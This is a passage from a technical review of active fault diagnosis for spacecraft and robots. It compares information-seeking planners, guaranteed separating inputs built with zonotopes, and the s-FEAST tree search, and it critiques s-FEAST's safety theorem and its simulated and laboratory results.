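5. It chooses the manoeuvre that should narrow the range of parameter values most, with a preference for shorter ones. If none remains, it follows a backup plan.
6. It uses the new measurements to rule out parameter values, then plans again.

With Dual-gatekeeper, the racing car completed its lap in 76.4 seconds, of which it spent only 10.5 exploring. A car that learned passively, from normal driving alone, took 77.1 seconds, and one that never updated its friction range took 245. Deliberate exploration therefore added very little to the improvement from passive learning. In simulations of a quadrotor with unknown air drag, Dual-gatekeeper beat passive learning by less than 0.2 seconds on two courses and by 0.8 seconds on a third. These are easy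 cases for passive learning because normal driving and flying reveal friction and drag. An unused brake would be a harder case because normal operation would not reveal its condition.

Dual-gatekeeper still needs a weight, because it uses a weighted sum to generate the informative manoeuvres in step 2. The safety check and budget then limit the damage a badly chosen weight can do. The budget applies to predicted costs, so the actual cost can exceed it.

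The main weakness of maximising information is that the planner may run a test just because the rules allow it. If two faults require the same response, it will still use fuel and accept risk to tell them apart. A test that adds a 5% chance of collision could pass a 90% safety limit, even though the drifting craft's expected loss would be about 50 units and the information would be worth only 1.5. A budget that includes collision losses would prevent this, but the planner would still rank the remaining tests by how much information they provide instead of what that information is worth. Naveed and colleagues list the effect of reduced uncertainty on future mission costs as future work.

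The safety check has limits too. For the racing car, the planner simulated each plan 1,000 times with random friction values and disturbances, then calculated an upper bound on the probability of failure. In one test on a slippery road, 22 of the 1,000 simulations of a manoeuvre failed. The planner accepted it because the upper bound was 4.1%, below the 5% limit, and the car exceeded its tyre-force limit when it carried out the plan. With a 1% limit, the planner rejected that manoeuvre and the car stayed within its limits for the eight seconds tested. The actual friction was at the bottom of the range the planner sampled, so the average over that range understated the danger to this car. An average over fault hypotheses can understate danger in the same way. Dual-gatekeeper also assumes that the vehicle's position and motion are known exactly, which is not a valid assumption for a craft with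 a faulty sensor.

#### Requiring a rate of learning

A planner can also reverse the roles and minimise the cost of the mission while requiring a minimum amount of learning. The usual requirement is *persistent excitation*:

∫ F(τ)ᵀ F(τ) dτ ≥ cI, over every interval of length T

F describes how strongly the unknown parameters affect the measurements, c is a positive constant and I is the identity matrix. The inequality requires the data in every interval to be informative about every parameter and every combination of parameters. If the unknowns are thruster strengths, the craft has to keep firing every thruster.

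Persistent excitation, the requirement that a controller's inputs keep producing informative data, prevents the controller from settling into a routine that yields no new information, and it can reveal a fault that develops later. But it also forces a craft that has already diagnosed its thrusters to keep testing them, even beside a docking port. Close to an obstacle, there may be no input that satisfies both the learning requirement and the safety limit. A weaker condition, *finite excitation*, requires only that the collected data be informative enough in total, so the craft can stop testing once it has enough. Under both conditions, a thruster that the craft will never need again counts as equally worth testing. Ongoing research on such guarantees includes *Planning to Learn* (2026), which concerns real-time robust control with guaranteed future learning.

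### Seeking information about future safety

A planner can avoid some irrelevant tests by asking a narrower question than which fault is present. Udupa and Fu (2026), in *Information-Driven Active Perception for k-step Predictive Safety Monitoring*, built a monitor that tries to find out whether a failure will occur within the next k steps. They define a variable W that is 1 if it will and 0 if it won't. The monitor chooses sensor queries to minimise

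average entropy of W, given the readings + α × cost of the queries

A query that distinguishes two states has no value to this monitor if both states lead to the same forecast of W. For example, if the drifting craft has already committed to a sidestep that doesn't use its brakes, the condition of the brakes doesn't affect whether it will collide.

Udupa and Fu tested the monitor on a simulated robot carrying a chemical between two laboratories while avoiding moving obstacles. The monitor could query at most one of ten local sensors at a time, and each sensor missed what it should have detected 15% of the time. They evaluated its forecasts with the *Brier score*, the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, so lower is better. For failures within one step, the monitor scored 0.056, compared with 0.179 for random queries and 0.015 for perfect knowledge of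 the current state. For failures within 15 steps, the corresponding scores were 0.140, 0.201 and 0.112. The monitor also spent less on queries than the random baseline.

These results show that choosing queries well improves safety forecasts. They don't show how much of the improvement comes from choosing queries to reduce uncertainty about future safety, because Udupa and Fu did not compare the monitor with one that minimised uncertainty about the current state. The monitor only chooses which sensors to read and does not steer the robot, so its queries cannot cause a collision as a thruster test can.

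Information about future safety is useless for a decision if it comes too late for a craft to act on it. Once the drifting craft can no longer sidestep, its brakes determine whether it will crash, so a reading of their condition greatly reduces the entropy of W. But braking is the only option left, whatever the reading, so a test to get that reading isn't worth any risk.

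## Test inputs guaranteed to separate the faults

If disturbances and sensor errors have known limits, a planner can look for a test that identifies the fault with certainty. It only has to work out which readings are possible under each fault hypothesis, not how probable they are.

Suppose the drifting craft's sensor always measures a change in speed to within 0.3 m/s. A brake pulse meant to slow the craft by 0.5 m/s gives a reading between 0.2 and 0.8 m/s if the brakes are healthy, and between −0.3 and 0.3 m/s if they are dead. A reading of 0.6 m/s proves that the brakes work, but 0.25 m/s fits both hypotheses. Doubling the pulse moves the healthy range to 0.7 to 1.3 m/s and leaves the other unchanged, so no reading can fit both. Any pulse that would slow a healthy craft by more than 0.6 m/s is enough, because the error can shift the reading by up to 0.3 m/s under either hypothesis.

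The general definition uses the *output set* of each hypothesis:

Y(φ, u) = all measurement sequences that fault φ can produce after input u

The set covers every starting state, disturbance and sensor error within the stated bounds. An input u is a *separating input* if

Y(φ, u) ∩ Y(ψ, u) = ∅ for every pair of different hypotheses φ and ψ

After the test, the software keeps only the hypotheses whose output sets contain the actual measurements. At most one can remain. If none remains, either the true fault is missing from the list or one of the bounds is wrong.

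Repeating a test helps less here than in statistical design, where averaging more readings reduces the error. Suppose the craft fires several pulses of 0.5 m/s and measures the effect of each one separately. Every reading could fall in the ambiguous range between 0.2 and 0.3 m/s, so no number of pulses guarantees a diagnosis. If the errors are independent and spread evenly over their range, two readings in a row are ambiguous only once in 36 tries, but a guarantee must cover even rare cases. The craft therefore needs either a larger pulse or a sensor that measures the total change since the test began.

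Partial faults are much harder to separate than complete ones. *Joint Observer Gain and Input Design for Asymptotic Active Fault Diagnosis* (Xu, Wan and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which a faulty actuator may have anywhere from 0 to 80% of its full strength. If the craft's brakes had this fault, a pulse that would slow the craft by p with healthy brakes would slow it by anything from 0 to 0.8p. The healthy and faulty ranges separate only when 0.2p exceeds 0.6 m/s, so p must be more than 3 m/s, three times the craft's closing speed. Designers can make separation easier by leaving out the mildest faults. *Geometry of Distance Protection* (2025), which designs test signals for locating faults in power grids, similarly reports that the output sets shrink if the designer considers only short circuits with no resistance.

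### Zonotopes

For a single reading, it is easy to check that two ranges don't overlap. With several sensors and several steps, each output set is a shape in many dimensions. Early methods described these shapes as general polytopes, which are solids with flat faces. According to *Closed-loop input design for guaranteed fault diagnosis using set-valued observers* (Raimondo, Marseglia and colleagues, 2016), adding and projecting polytopes in the usual description becomes extremely slow and numerically unstable above about ten dimensions.

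A *zonotope* is a simpler kind of polytope:

Z = { c + Gξ : every component of ξ lies between −1 and 1 }

Here c is the centre, and each column of the matrix G, called a generator, is a direction in which the shape extends equally both ways. Suppose the craft measures its speed to within 0.3 m/s and its distance from the obstacle to within 0.5 m. The possible readings for one true state form a rectangle with two generators. Suppose also that an unknown push can change the speed by up to 0.1 m/s and, over the same interval, the distance by up to 0.1 m. This stretches the rectangle diagonally into a hexagon, which the software can represent just by adding a third column to G.

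In a linear model, the input moves the centre of each output set but does not change its shape. The software can therefore compute the shapes once and use them for every candidate input. For each pair of hypotheses, it combines the two shapes into a single zonotope Z(φ, ψ) and checks that

N(φ, ψ) u lies outside Z(φ, ψ)

where N(φ, ψ) u is the difference that the input makes between the two predictions. In the running example this difference is the size of the pulse, and the zonotope is the range from −0.6 to 0.6 m/s.

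This form also shows when a separating input exists. The zonotope has a finite size, so if the two hypotheses respond differently, a large enough input can produce a point outside it. If they respond identically, as the weak brakes and the weak speed sensor do when the craft fires only its brakes, N is zero and no input can separate them.

### Choosing the least harmful test

Scott, Findeisen and colleagues (2014), in *Input Design for Guaranteed Fault Diagnosis Using Zonotopes*, first describe the whole set of separating inputs and then choose the one that interferes least with the vehicle's other control aims. Their successors rank inputs by length, so the shortest test wins. Among tests of equal length, they minimise

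J(u) = Σ uₖᵀ R uₖ

where the matrix R sets how undesirable it is to use each actuator.

Finding the best input is difficult because each pair of hypotheses cuts a hole out of the permitted inputs. Even in the running example, the change in speed must be above 0.6 m/s or below −0.6 m/s, so an optimiser that moves smoothly from one candidate to the next can get stuck on the wrong side. Scott and colleagues show that the problem is equivalent to a *mixed-integer quadratic program*, which has a quadratic cost and some variables that can only be 0 or 1. These variables record which side of each hole the input is on. Standard solvers can find the best solution, though the time they take can grow steeply with the size of the program.

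The number of yes-or-no variables is proportional to the number of generators, so the software can save time by enclosing each zonotope in a slightly larger one with fewer generators. The resulting test may be bigger than necessary, but it still separates the faults. *ZETA* (2025), a software library for diagnosis with zonotopes, includes the method and a variant with a linear objective function.

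The cost J measures the size of the commands, not where they send the vehicle. Two pulses of the same size from the same thruster have the same J in open space and beside an antenna, so safety near an obstacle has to come from constraints.

### Limits on the input and the state

Limits on the input, such as the maximum thrust, can be written directly as constraints in the optimization problem. Limits on the state are harder to impose because the vehicle's path depends on the fault. Massa and Paulson, in *Optimal Input Design for Guaranteed Fault Diagnosis of Nonlinear Systems*, require every state the vehicle could reach during the test to be safe under every fault scenario on the list. Unlike a chance constraint averaged over the hypotheses, this condition never accepts a plan that is fatal under a few of them, provided the true fault is on the list and the bounds hold.

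Suppose each brake pulse changes the craft's speed by at most 0.5 m/s and the sensor measures the total change since the test began. The craft then needs two pulses to exceed 0.6 m/s. As before, two pulses bring it 4 m closer if the brakes are dead, and it needs another 5 m to turn away. The test therefore requires 9 m, so it is possible from 10 m, but from 8.5 m no separating input stays within the limits.

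The program then has no solution, and the planner has several options. It can allow a longer test if the craft has enough room. It can merge hypotheses that require the same response. It can also accept some uncertainty. *Active Fault Diagnosis via Reachable Set Separation using Interval Methods* (2019) minimises a measure of how much the output ranges overlap, subject to limits on the input. From 8.5 m, a single pulse would still distinguish the hypotheses five times out of six if the errors are spread evenly over their range. If that isn't reliable enough, the craft should sidestep without a diagnosis.

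A failed search proves that there is no separating input, but only if the software used the exact output sets. With enlarged zonotopes, the search may miss a test that would have worked.

Sensor error alone can leave no permitted test that guarantees a diagnosis. From 10 m the craft has time for two pulses totalling 1 m/s, so it can guarantee a diagnosis only if the error stays below 0.5 m/s. *Exact Noise Limits for Bounded Scalar Stabilization Experiments* (2026) derives similar limits for a related problem, in which an experiment must yield enough information to stabilise a system with one state variable. At or above each limit, some permitted disturbance prevents every permitted input from yielding that information. The limits assume the designer knows the true system, so they are a best case for a designer who doesn't.

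Massa and Paulson's own contribution is a method for nonlinear systems, where the input can change the shape of the output sets and the zonotope method no longer applies directly. They use a slow but rigorous check that accepts or rejects any proposed input. A neural network learns from the results which inputs are likely to pass, and the software uses its limited number of checks on the most informative candidates. Because the guarantee comes from the rigorous check, a mistake by the network can waste time or miss a gentler test but can't certify a bad one. The method allows a fault to appear or change during the test, but this greatly increases the number of scenarios to separate. Five possible conditions over four steps give 625 scenarios and 195,000 pairs to separate, compared with ten pairs if the fault stays constant.

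### Replanning after each reading

A test designed in advance has to work for the worst possible errors, but the actual errors are usually smaller. Suppose the craft plans two pulses of slightly more than 0.3 m/s each, the smallest pair that guarantees a diagnosis. After the first pulse, readings up to 0.3 m/s fit dead brakes and readings from 0 to 0.6 m/s fit healthy ones. If the errors are spread evenly, half of all readings fit only one hypothesis, and the craft can skip the second pulse. On average it commands a total change of 0.45 m/s instead of 0.6.

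With more than two hypotheses, the craft can also change the rest of the test. If the first reading clears the brakes, the remaining hypotheses may differ only in a side thruster, and the craft has no reason to fire the brakes again. The method of Raimondo, Marseglia and colleagues works as follows:

1. It computes the shortest and least costly input sequence that separates all the hypotheses.
2. It applies the next input in the sequence and takes a reading.
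3. It removes every hypothesis that cannot explain the readings.
4. For each remaining hypothesis, it computes the set of states the vehicle could now be in. A program that does this is called a *set-valued observer*.
5. It designs a new separating sequence that starts from those sets.
6. It adopts the new sequence if it is shorter than the rest of the old one, or equally long and less costly. Otherwise it keeps the old one, and returns to step 2 until the test is complete.

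The comparison in step 6 preserves the guarantee. With an exact observer, the new plan would never be worse than the old one. But exact sets soon become too complicated to store, so the software replaces them with simpler, larger sets, and a plan based on those can be worse than the old plan or may not exist. The software can always fall back on the old plan, which let Raimondo and colleagues prove that the test never takes longer than the original design.

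Step 4 also requires a better kind of set, because it keeps only the states that agree with both the prediction and the reading, and the intersection of two zonotopes is generally not a zonotope. A *constrained zonotope* adds linear equations that the components of ξ must satisfy. It can represent any bounded convex polytope, including asymmetric ones, and its intersections are easy to compute exactly. *Set-based state estimation and fault diagnosis of linear discrete-time descriptor systems* (Rego, Raimondo and Raffo, 2020) uses the same equations to include fixed relations between state variables, such as those that a robot's joints impose.

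The tighter sets can make a test much faster to design. In one of the 2016 paper's examples, a system with ten state variables had one healthy model and two faulty ones that differed from it in only a few coefficients. A laptop took 129 seconds to design a five-step guaranteed test with ordinary zonotopes, but only 5.92 seconds to design a four-step one with constrained zonotopes. Most of the saving in computing time came from the test being shorter. Even so, spending 5.92 seconds on a single plan would use more than half the time the drifting craft has before impact.

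The main obstacle to replanning is computing time. Marseglia and Raimondo warn that solving the problem again at every step can take too long to be practical. *Active Fault Diagnosis using Moving Horizon Input Design*, by Raimondo, Braatz and Scott, tested an earlier version of the method in 10,000 simulated runs. Replanning substantially reduced the average length and size of the test compared with a fixed design. But each new plan took 0.52 seconds on a desktop computer, even though the simulated system had only two state variables and four possible faults.

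Both papers therefore also describe a version that divides the possible readings and inputs into cells and computes a separating input for each cell in advance, so the software only has to look it up during the test. In a 2016 example with three state variables, two inputs and two sensors, filling the 20,736 cells took 7.6 hours on one processor core. The stored tests were shorter and smaller on average than a fixed test, but not as good as replanning from scratch, because each has to work for every reading in its cell. A third sensor, divided as finely as the other two, would multiply the number of cells by 36. At the reported 0.97 seconds per cell, computing inputs that separate all three models would then take more than eight days, which is acceptable before a launch but not after an unexpected change to the vehicle.

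Xu and colleagues avoid the separation constraints, which they consider the source of the heavy computation. Each hypothesis has an observer that predicts a set of outputs. The observer's *gain* (a number, or a matrix when there are several sensors) sets how strongly it corrects itself after each reading. The gain affects the size of the predicted sets, while the input affects the distance between them. Earlier methods of this type chose the gain and input separately, but Xu and colleagues choose them together to push the actual measurements as far as possible outside the sets of the wrong hypotheses.

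Xu and colleagues simulated the gain design alone, with constant inputs and two actuators, each of which could drop to 55% of its strength. The observers found the first fault after one step and the second after 13. With an added condition that guarantees stable observers, the same diagnoses took 13 and 15 steps. The joint method improves the separation gradually and sets no deadline for completing it, so it suits a satellite in an empty orbit better than a craft with room for only two pulses.

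### The price of certainty

All of these guarantees depend on the bounds, which engineers have to determine. One of the 2016 examples is an electric motor with either a raised resistance or a disconnected coil. Raimondo and colleagues allowed for 5% errors in four of the motor's parameters by treating them as an extra disturbance and computing its largest possible effect. That calculation assumes a current of at most 2 A and a speed of at most 150 rad/s in either direction. The guarantee would not cover a test that drove the motor outside this range. The test could raise or lower the normal 6 V supply by up to 6 V, which means it could double the supply or cut it to zero.

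Many sensor errors have no firm limit. Earlier versions of the running example used a normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 0.25 m/s, and 23% of such errors are larger than 0.3 m/s. Suppose an engineer assumes the 0.3 m/s bound anyway and uses the smallest separating pulse, just over 0.6 m/s. If the brakes are dead, about 12% of readings will fall in the healthy range, and the software will report with certainty that the brakes work. A statistical method that used the same pulse and chose the more probable hypothesis would be wrong just as often, but it would also report the risk of error.

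A wider bound makes the diagnosis more reliable but requires a larger test. A bound of three standard deviations, or 0.75 m/s, covers 99.7% of errors but requires a change of more than 1.5 m/s. That takes four pulses, and if the brakes have failed, it will be too late to turn away by the time the test ends. A statistical test of the combined effect of two pulses would finish in time, with a 2.3% chance of error. For sensors like this one, the statistical approach seems clearly better. The guaranteed approach is more suitable where the limits are physical, or where the vehicle has enough room and thrust for a wide bound.

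One advantage of a large test is that it can reveal a wrong assumption, because it leaves a gap between the output sets. With the doubled pulse and the 0.3 m/s bound, no listed hypothesis allows a reading between 0.3 and 0.7 m/s. If the brakes have half their strength, and that fault is not listed, the reading will lie between 0.2 and 0.8 m/s. If errors are evenly spread, two thirds of such readings fall in the gap and show that the model is wrong. The other third fit healthy or dead brakes, so the software accepts a wrong diagnosis. The smallest separating pulse leaves almost no gap, so the software would nearly always misdiagnose this fault.

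*Active Fault Identification and Robust Control for Unknown Bounded Faults* addresses part of this problem by treating the fault as an unknown quantity within known bounds. The fault's exact size does not have to be listed, but the bounds must still be correct.

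## Tree search for safe and informative actions

Guaranteed tests need firm limits on every error, and often more room than a craft near an obstacle has. A probabilistic planner can instead accept a small risk and choose each action based on the latest reading. *Online tree-based planning for active spacecraft fault estimation and collision avoidance* (Ragan, Rivière and colleagues, 2024) presents such a planner, *Safe Fault Estimation via Active Sensing Tree search* (s-FEAST). The planner adds a safety test to FEAST, the tree search that chooses informative actions but ignores obstacles. Ragan's thesis explains the method, its proofs and its tests at length.

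### What earlier planners lacked

Some constrained POMDP planners that predate s-FEAST give each action a cost as well as a reward and keep the total expected cost within a budget. Several extend POMCP and can plan while the vehicle is moving. But they limit only the average cost, so a plan can stay within the budget even if it occasionally leads to disaster.

Other planners limit the probability of breaking a constraint, as Santana, Thiebaux and Williams do with execution risk. Ragan found that such methods either worked out their policies in advance, handled only linear systems with normally distributed noise, or planned in real time without formal guarantees. They are poorly suited to a craft with a hidden fault, because its belief is a mixture of very different predictions and it has to plan within seconds.

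The reward has to depend on the belief for a planner to look for faults; a safety constraint alone isn't enough. Researchers had already used such rewards, including the sum of squared probabilities that FEAST uses, but typically for vehicles with known dynamics and no safety limits. Ragan also cites a planner that modelled fault estimation as a POMDP but accounted for the hidden state only in the first step, so it assigned no value to tests.

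In *Predictive System Reconfiguration for Fulfillment of Future Mission Requirements*, Leao, Rosca and colleagues addressed a similar problem, using tree search to reconfigure a simulated ship as its engines and motors wear out. Each node holds a set of samples of the ship's possible condition, and the reward falls as the probability of missing a power requirement rises. To save computation, they avoided the POMDP and did not simulate future measurements. The search can therefore choose a configuration that slows the wear, but it does not reward an action for revealing how worn a part is.

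### One search, step by step

s-FEAST starts each decision from the current belief, which consists of a probability for every fault hypothesis and a Kalman filter for each. It then simulates many possible futures. In Ragan's tests each simulation covered four steps of one second, and the planner chose from 20 combinations of up to three thrusters. A single simulation goes as follows:

1. It draws a fault and a physical state at random from the current belief and treats them as true.
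2. It picks an action by POMCP's rule, which favours actions that have scored well so far or that the search has rarely tried.
3. It simulates the motion that the drawn fault would cause, then a noisy sensor reading.
4. It updates the belief with the marginalised filter, using only the action and the reading, because the real craft would not know the fault.
5. It draws 100 physical states from the new belief and applies the Chebyshev test for 90% safety.
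6. It scores the belief. A belief that fails the test scores zero, and one that passes gets a high score that rises with certainty about the fault.
7. It repeats steps 2 to 6 until it is four steps deep, then adds up the scores and updates the average of every action along the path.

When planning time runs out, the craft carries out the first action with the best average. It then takes a real reading, updates its belief and starts a new search. The planner can stop after any number of simulations and still return an action, which is useful when the time available varies.

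The safety check in step 5 applies to the belief after the simulated reading, so the search can penalise a test action that would reveal the fault too late for the craft to respond.

### A score that puts safety first

Standard tree search maximises a total score and has no separate way to handle a constraint. Ragan therefore builds the constraint into the score:

- score(b) = 0 if the belief b fails the safety test
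- score(b) = r₀ + (1 − r₀) G(b) if it passes

G, the sum of squared fault probabilities, lies between 0 and 1. The constant r₀ is a safety bonus and must be large enough that no amount of information can outweigh an unsafe step.

The required size follows from comparing two extreme paths of K steps. The worst fully safe path reveals nothing and scores K r₀. The best path with an unsafe step scores 1 at every other step, so it totals K − 1. The bonus must therefore exceed (K − 1) ÷ K. Ragan uses r₀ = K ÷ (K + 1), which satisfies this for any number of steps:

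K r₀ = K² ÷ (K + 1) > (K² − 1) ÷ (K + 1) = K − 1

With four steps, r₀ is 0.8. A fully safe path scores at least 3.2, and a path with an unsafe step scores at most 3. On the laboratory robot, Ragan also discounted each later step by a further 10%. This shrinks the gap from 0.2 to about 0.04, but the fully safe path still scores higher.

Because of the bonus, information is worth little. The difference between knowing nothing about the fault and knowing it for certain is worth at most 0.2 per step with a four-step look-ahead, and at most 0.1 with a nine-step one. A longer look-ahead therefore makes it harder to tell a good test from a poor one, unless the planner also runs more simulations.

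### When the outcome is random

Ragan uses this comparison to prove a stronger claim about the constrained problem, in which every belief that a policy can lead to, after any possible readings, must pass the safety test. If that problem has a best policy, then the policy with the highest *expected* total score also solves it.

The comparison of paths is correct, but the theorem doesn't follow from it. A policy leads to many different paths, depending on the noise and the true fault, and its expected score averages over all of them. A high score on the safe paths can outweigh a low score on a few unsafe ones. The following counterexample, which is not Ragan's, uses his reward with four steps:

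| | Cautious policy | Bold policy |
|---|---|---|
| G at each step | 0.3 | 0.9 |
| Runs with one unsafe step | none | 10% |
| Total score of a safe run | 3.44 | 3.92 |
| Total score of a run with an unsafe step | none occur | 2.94 |
| Expected total score | 3.44 | 3.82 |

Only the cautious policy satisfies the constraint, but the planner ranks the bold one higher. It would still do so if 48% of the bold policy's runs included an unsafe step.

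The error is in the proof's step from paths to policies. According to that step, any policy with some chance of an unsafe belief has an expected score below K r₀. This is true if the unsafe belief is certain to occur. But if it occurs with probability p, the expected score can be as high as K − p, which is below K r₀ only when p is greater than K ÷ (K + 1). With four steps, the reward is therefore guaranteed to rule out a policy only if more than 80% of its runs include an unsafe belief.

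A belief fails an exact 90% safety test whether the probability of collision is 11% or 100%, so an unsafe belief may not lead to a crash. But suppose the 10% of the bold policy's beliefs that are unsafe all mean a certain collision, and the rest only just meet the 90% limit. The overall probability of collision at that step is then 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.1, or 19%, almost twice the 10% the operator accepted.

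A larger bonus reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. r₀ would have to exceed 0.9975 to reject every policy with at least a 1% chance of an unsafe step. Information would then contribute at most 0.0025 per step, too little for a search with a few hundred simulations to detect. The planner would probably do better to track each branch's risk separately and discard branches that exceed the limit.

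*Do Robots Dream of Random Trees?* (Rivière, 2024) presents an earlier version of s-FEAST, based on the manuscript then under review at *Science Robotics*, with the same reward and theorem. The abstract of the published article also says that s-FEAST converges to optimal policies. With exact belief updates and enough simulations and samples, the search does approach the policy with the highest expected score, but the claim that this policy must also satisfy the safety constraint is wrong. The reward is better understood as a strong incentive to stay safe, and how well it works has to be tested in experiments.

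### The simulated tests

Ragan simulated a craft that moves and turns in a plane, with ten actuators and six sensors. The craft started 10 m from a round obstacle and, for 15 seconds, had to avoid the obstacle and stay within 25 m of its starting point. The planner considered 40 fault hypotheses and gave each the same starting probability. Ragan ran 1,000 trials of each scenario and counted a trial as safe only if the craft was safe at every step.

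Some of the conditions were favourable. The craft began with an almost exact estimate of its position and speed. In the scenarios with all-or-nothing faults, at least one sensor for each direction of movement always worked. This excludes a case like DART's, in which the navigation data were misleading.

Four other ways of choosing actions served as baselines. As in the FEAST tests, all of them shared the marginalised filter:

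- *Random* fired thrusters without considering safety.
- *Greedy* simulated each action once and took the safe one with the best immediate information reward.
- *The barrier controller* changed the craft's motion only when the next state would otherwise be unsafe.
- *Sequential convex programming* (SCP) planned a safe path over several steps by solving a series of simplified problems.

Like the barrier controller, SCP assumed that the most probable fault was the true one and kept a margin around each obstacle.

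In the first scenario, the craft started at rest with up to three components dead. The greedy and random methods diagnosed faults about as well as s-FEAST, but stayed safe in only 16.9% and 17.4% of trials. The barrier controller and SCP were much safer because they did almost nothing until danger was close. As a result, they found the right fault in only 20.8% and 19.5% of trials. As intended, s-FEAST avoided this trade-off, with good diagnosis and safety at about the 90% target.

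The second scenario had the same starting position, but components could be weak or biased instead of dead. A biased thruster pushes the craft without any command, so every method diagnosed faults better than in the first scenario. The same push made the craft harder to control, and every method was less safe.

The remaining scenarios put the craft on a collision course at 1 m/s, with the same fault in every trial. In one, both retro-thrusters were dead. In the other, both had lost 80% of their strength, and the two forward thrusters were stuck on at 10% of full thrust. The craft was safe to the end in these proportions of trials:

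| Method | Dead retro-thrusters | Weak retro-thrusters and stuck forward thrusters |
|---|---|---|
| s-FEAST, 200 simulations per decision | 77.8% | 84.9% |
| s-FEAST, 80 simulations per decision | 62.4% | 69.9% |
| Barrier controller | 39.7% | 3.6% |
| SCP | 35.4% | 0.1% |
| Greedy | 0.5% | 1.1% |
| Random | 0.4% | 0.5% |

Rivière's earlier figures for s-FEAST are similar, at 59.1% and 67.2% with 80 simulations and 79.5% and 86.8% with 200. The differences between the earlier and later figures are about what chance would produce between two sets of 1,000 trials.

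When the retro-thrusters were dead, the barrier controller and SCP got no information about the fault until they tried to avoid the obstacle, which was often too late. The stuck forward thrusters left even less time. In Ragan's model, each thruster pushes a 1 kg craft with 1 N, so the two stuck thrusters add 0.2 m/s every second. A craft that would otherwise coast into the obstacle in 10 seconds would hit it in about 6.

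s-FEAST did better with the weak retro-thrusters than with the dead ones. Ragan says that the craft had to turn before it could reliably avoid a collision in either case. But by the figures in his model, the two weak retro-thrusters together still push twice as hard as the two stuck ones, so the craft could slow down a little without turning. That may explain the difference. The constant push also reveals part of the fault without a test.

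A separate run at 2 m/s, with both retro-thrusters dead, shows the benefit of planning. s-FEAST steered the craft to one side of the obstacle before it had identified the fault. It had mostly identified the dead thrusters by the third step, then needed another seven steps to turn the craft and stop it. A controller that waited for a firm diagnosis before moving aside would have had less room for this manoeuvre.

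The baselines are rather weak, though. Ragan chose the barrier controller's most permissive setting, which let the craft approach at any speed as long as the next state was safe. A stricter setting would have made it brake earlier and so expose the dead thrusters earlier. Ragan cites barrier methods that work with beliefs or protect against every possible fault, but did not test them or any of the earlier chance-constrained POMDP planners. The results are good evidence that a controller should not act as if the most probable fault were certain, but they don't show that tree search is the best way to avoid that mistake.

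### Why the craft still crashed

On the collision course, s-FEAST fell well short of 90% safety. Increasing the number of simulations from 80 to 200 raised safety by about 15 percentage points in both scenarios. With 20 possible first actions, 80 simulations give each action an average of four tries. If an action leads to an unsafe path 20% of the time, four tries will miss the danger 41% of the time. Ten tries, the average with 200 simulations, will miss it only 11% of the time.

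The short look-ahead probably matters too. A craft that coasts at 1 m/s from a distance of 10 m is still 6 m from the obstacle after four seconds, so coasting appears safe at the first decision. Recovery takes longer, because two thrusters that turn the craft without pushing it would need about 5.6 seconds for a quarter turn, based on the figures in Ragan's model. The search can therefore accept a path that is safe for four seconds but leaves too little time to turn. Starek and colleagues avoid this by requiring an escape manoeuvre from every state, which s-FEAST does not do.

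Even within its four seconds, the search may not find good responses to what a test reveals. The planner rounds simulated readings to the nearest 0.125 m or 0.125 radians so that similar readings can share a node. But each of the six sensors has a noise of 0.4 in the same units, so two simulated readings after the same action would round to the same values on all six at most about once in two million pairs. With these settings, almost every simulation enters a new node after its first action, with no earlier results to guide the next choice. The test's score then reflects what happens if the craft responds more or less at random. This makes a test look more dangerous than it is when a good response exists, and makes two tests hard to compare when only one leaves time for a good response.

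The score also doesn't distinguish more dangerous unsafe beliefs from less dangerous ones. A belief with a 15% probability of collision and one with a 95% probability both score zero. If every available path breaks the 90% limit, the planner can still prefer those that break it at fewer steps. A craft on a collision course is especially likely to have only such paths available.

Two further causes may be the averaging over faults and the use of an expected score, since each can let a dangerous plan through.

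Ragan didn't vary the look-ahead or the starting probabilities on the collision course, so the results can't show how much each cause contributed. Ragan, Rivière and colleagues released data with the true state, the belief and the action at every step of each trial. Other researchers could use it to count how many crashes followed a belief that had passed the safety test. If most did, the constraint is too weak. If most of the craft that crashed had already failed the test several steps earlier, the search probably reacted too late.

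### The laboratory robot

Ragan also tested s-FEAST on the floating robot he had used for FEAST. The robot drifted towards a model comet with both of its own retro-thrusters disabled, so it had to turn before it could slow down. At each step, it had to keep the probability of avoiding both the comet and the walls of the room at 90% or higher. It identified the fault, avoided the comet and moved back into open space.

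Ragan tested two other controllers in the same situation. FEAST, which ignores safety, crashed into the comet. The barrier controller also did not prevent a collision, and its fault estimate diverged. These runs show that neither informative actions nor a safety rule was enough on its own, at least in the forms tested.

The test used a physical robot but simulated its faults in software, which disabled thrusters and added noise to the measurements. The true fault therefore matched one of the hypotheses exactly. Cameras in the room measured the robot's position and orientation, whereas a spacecraft would depend on its own sensors. A real damaged thruster might leak, respond late or work intermittently, and the test provides little evidence about such cases.

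Ragan documents one run of each controller in detail and gives no success rate. The planner ran on a four-core 1.1 GHz processor and had 0.78 seconds for each decision, enough for about 85 simulations. In the closest simulated test, which used 80 simulations per decision, the craft stayed safe 62.4% of the time. One successful run would be unsurprising at that rate, so the demonstration is evidence that the method can run in real time but does not show that it is reliable.

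Making the search safer by running more simulations would require a faster computer. At the robot's rate, 200 simulations would take about 1.8 seconds, but the robot acts every 1.3 seconds. Ragan's largest simulated searches used 2,000 simulations per decision, which would take about 18 seconds at that rate, long enough for the craft in the simulated collision course to hit the obstacle.

The Kalman filters take up most of this time, and the safety test adds little. On a small computer designed for robots, the average planning time with the test was within one standard deviation of the time without it.

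Ragan tried several ways to speed up the search. Compiling the filter calculations made them about 50 times faster. Moving them to a graphics processor slowed the search, because the program had to return to the main processor at every branch of the tree. He then rewrote the tree as a set of arrays so that the processor could predict which instructions would come next. This version handled deep searches better when the state was fully known, but for fault diagnosis it was still a few tenths of a second slower than the ordinary tree, probably because it recalculated beliefs that the ordinary version could reuse.

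According to Caltech's *New approach to autonomous vehicle safety*, the team also adapted s-FEAST to a tracked ground vehicle and tested it successfully.

### Where the method can be used

Ragan envisages s-FEAST as an emergency measure. It would stay off during normal operation, then take over the spacecraft's spare computing power when a fault is suspected or a dangerous situation arises. This limits the fuel and computation it uses. However, a planner triggered by a suspicious reading would start too late to find a silent fault such as dead retro-thrusters. Ragan also proposes running tests at scheduled times, which suits such faults better and lets mission planners set aside fuel in advance.

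He expects the method to work best on craft that have many redundant components and minutes to find the fault. If there are only seconds, he suggests that switching to a backup system may be necessary. The simulated collision course was therefore harder than the intended use. A craft with several minutes could run much larger searches, but it would also need to look much further ahead than four seconds.

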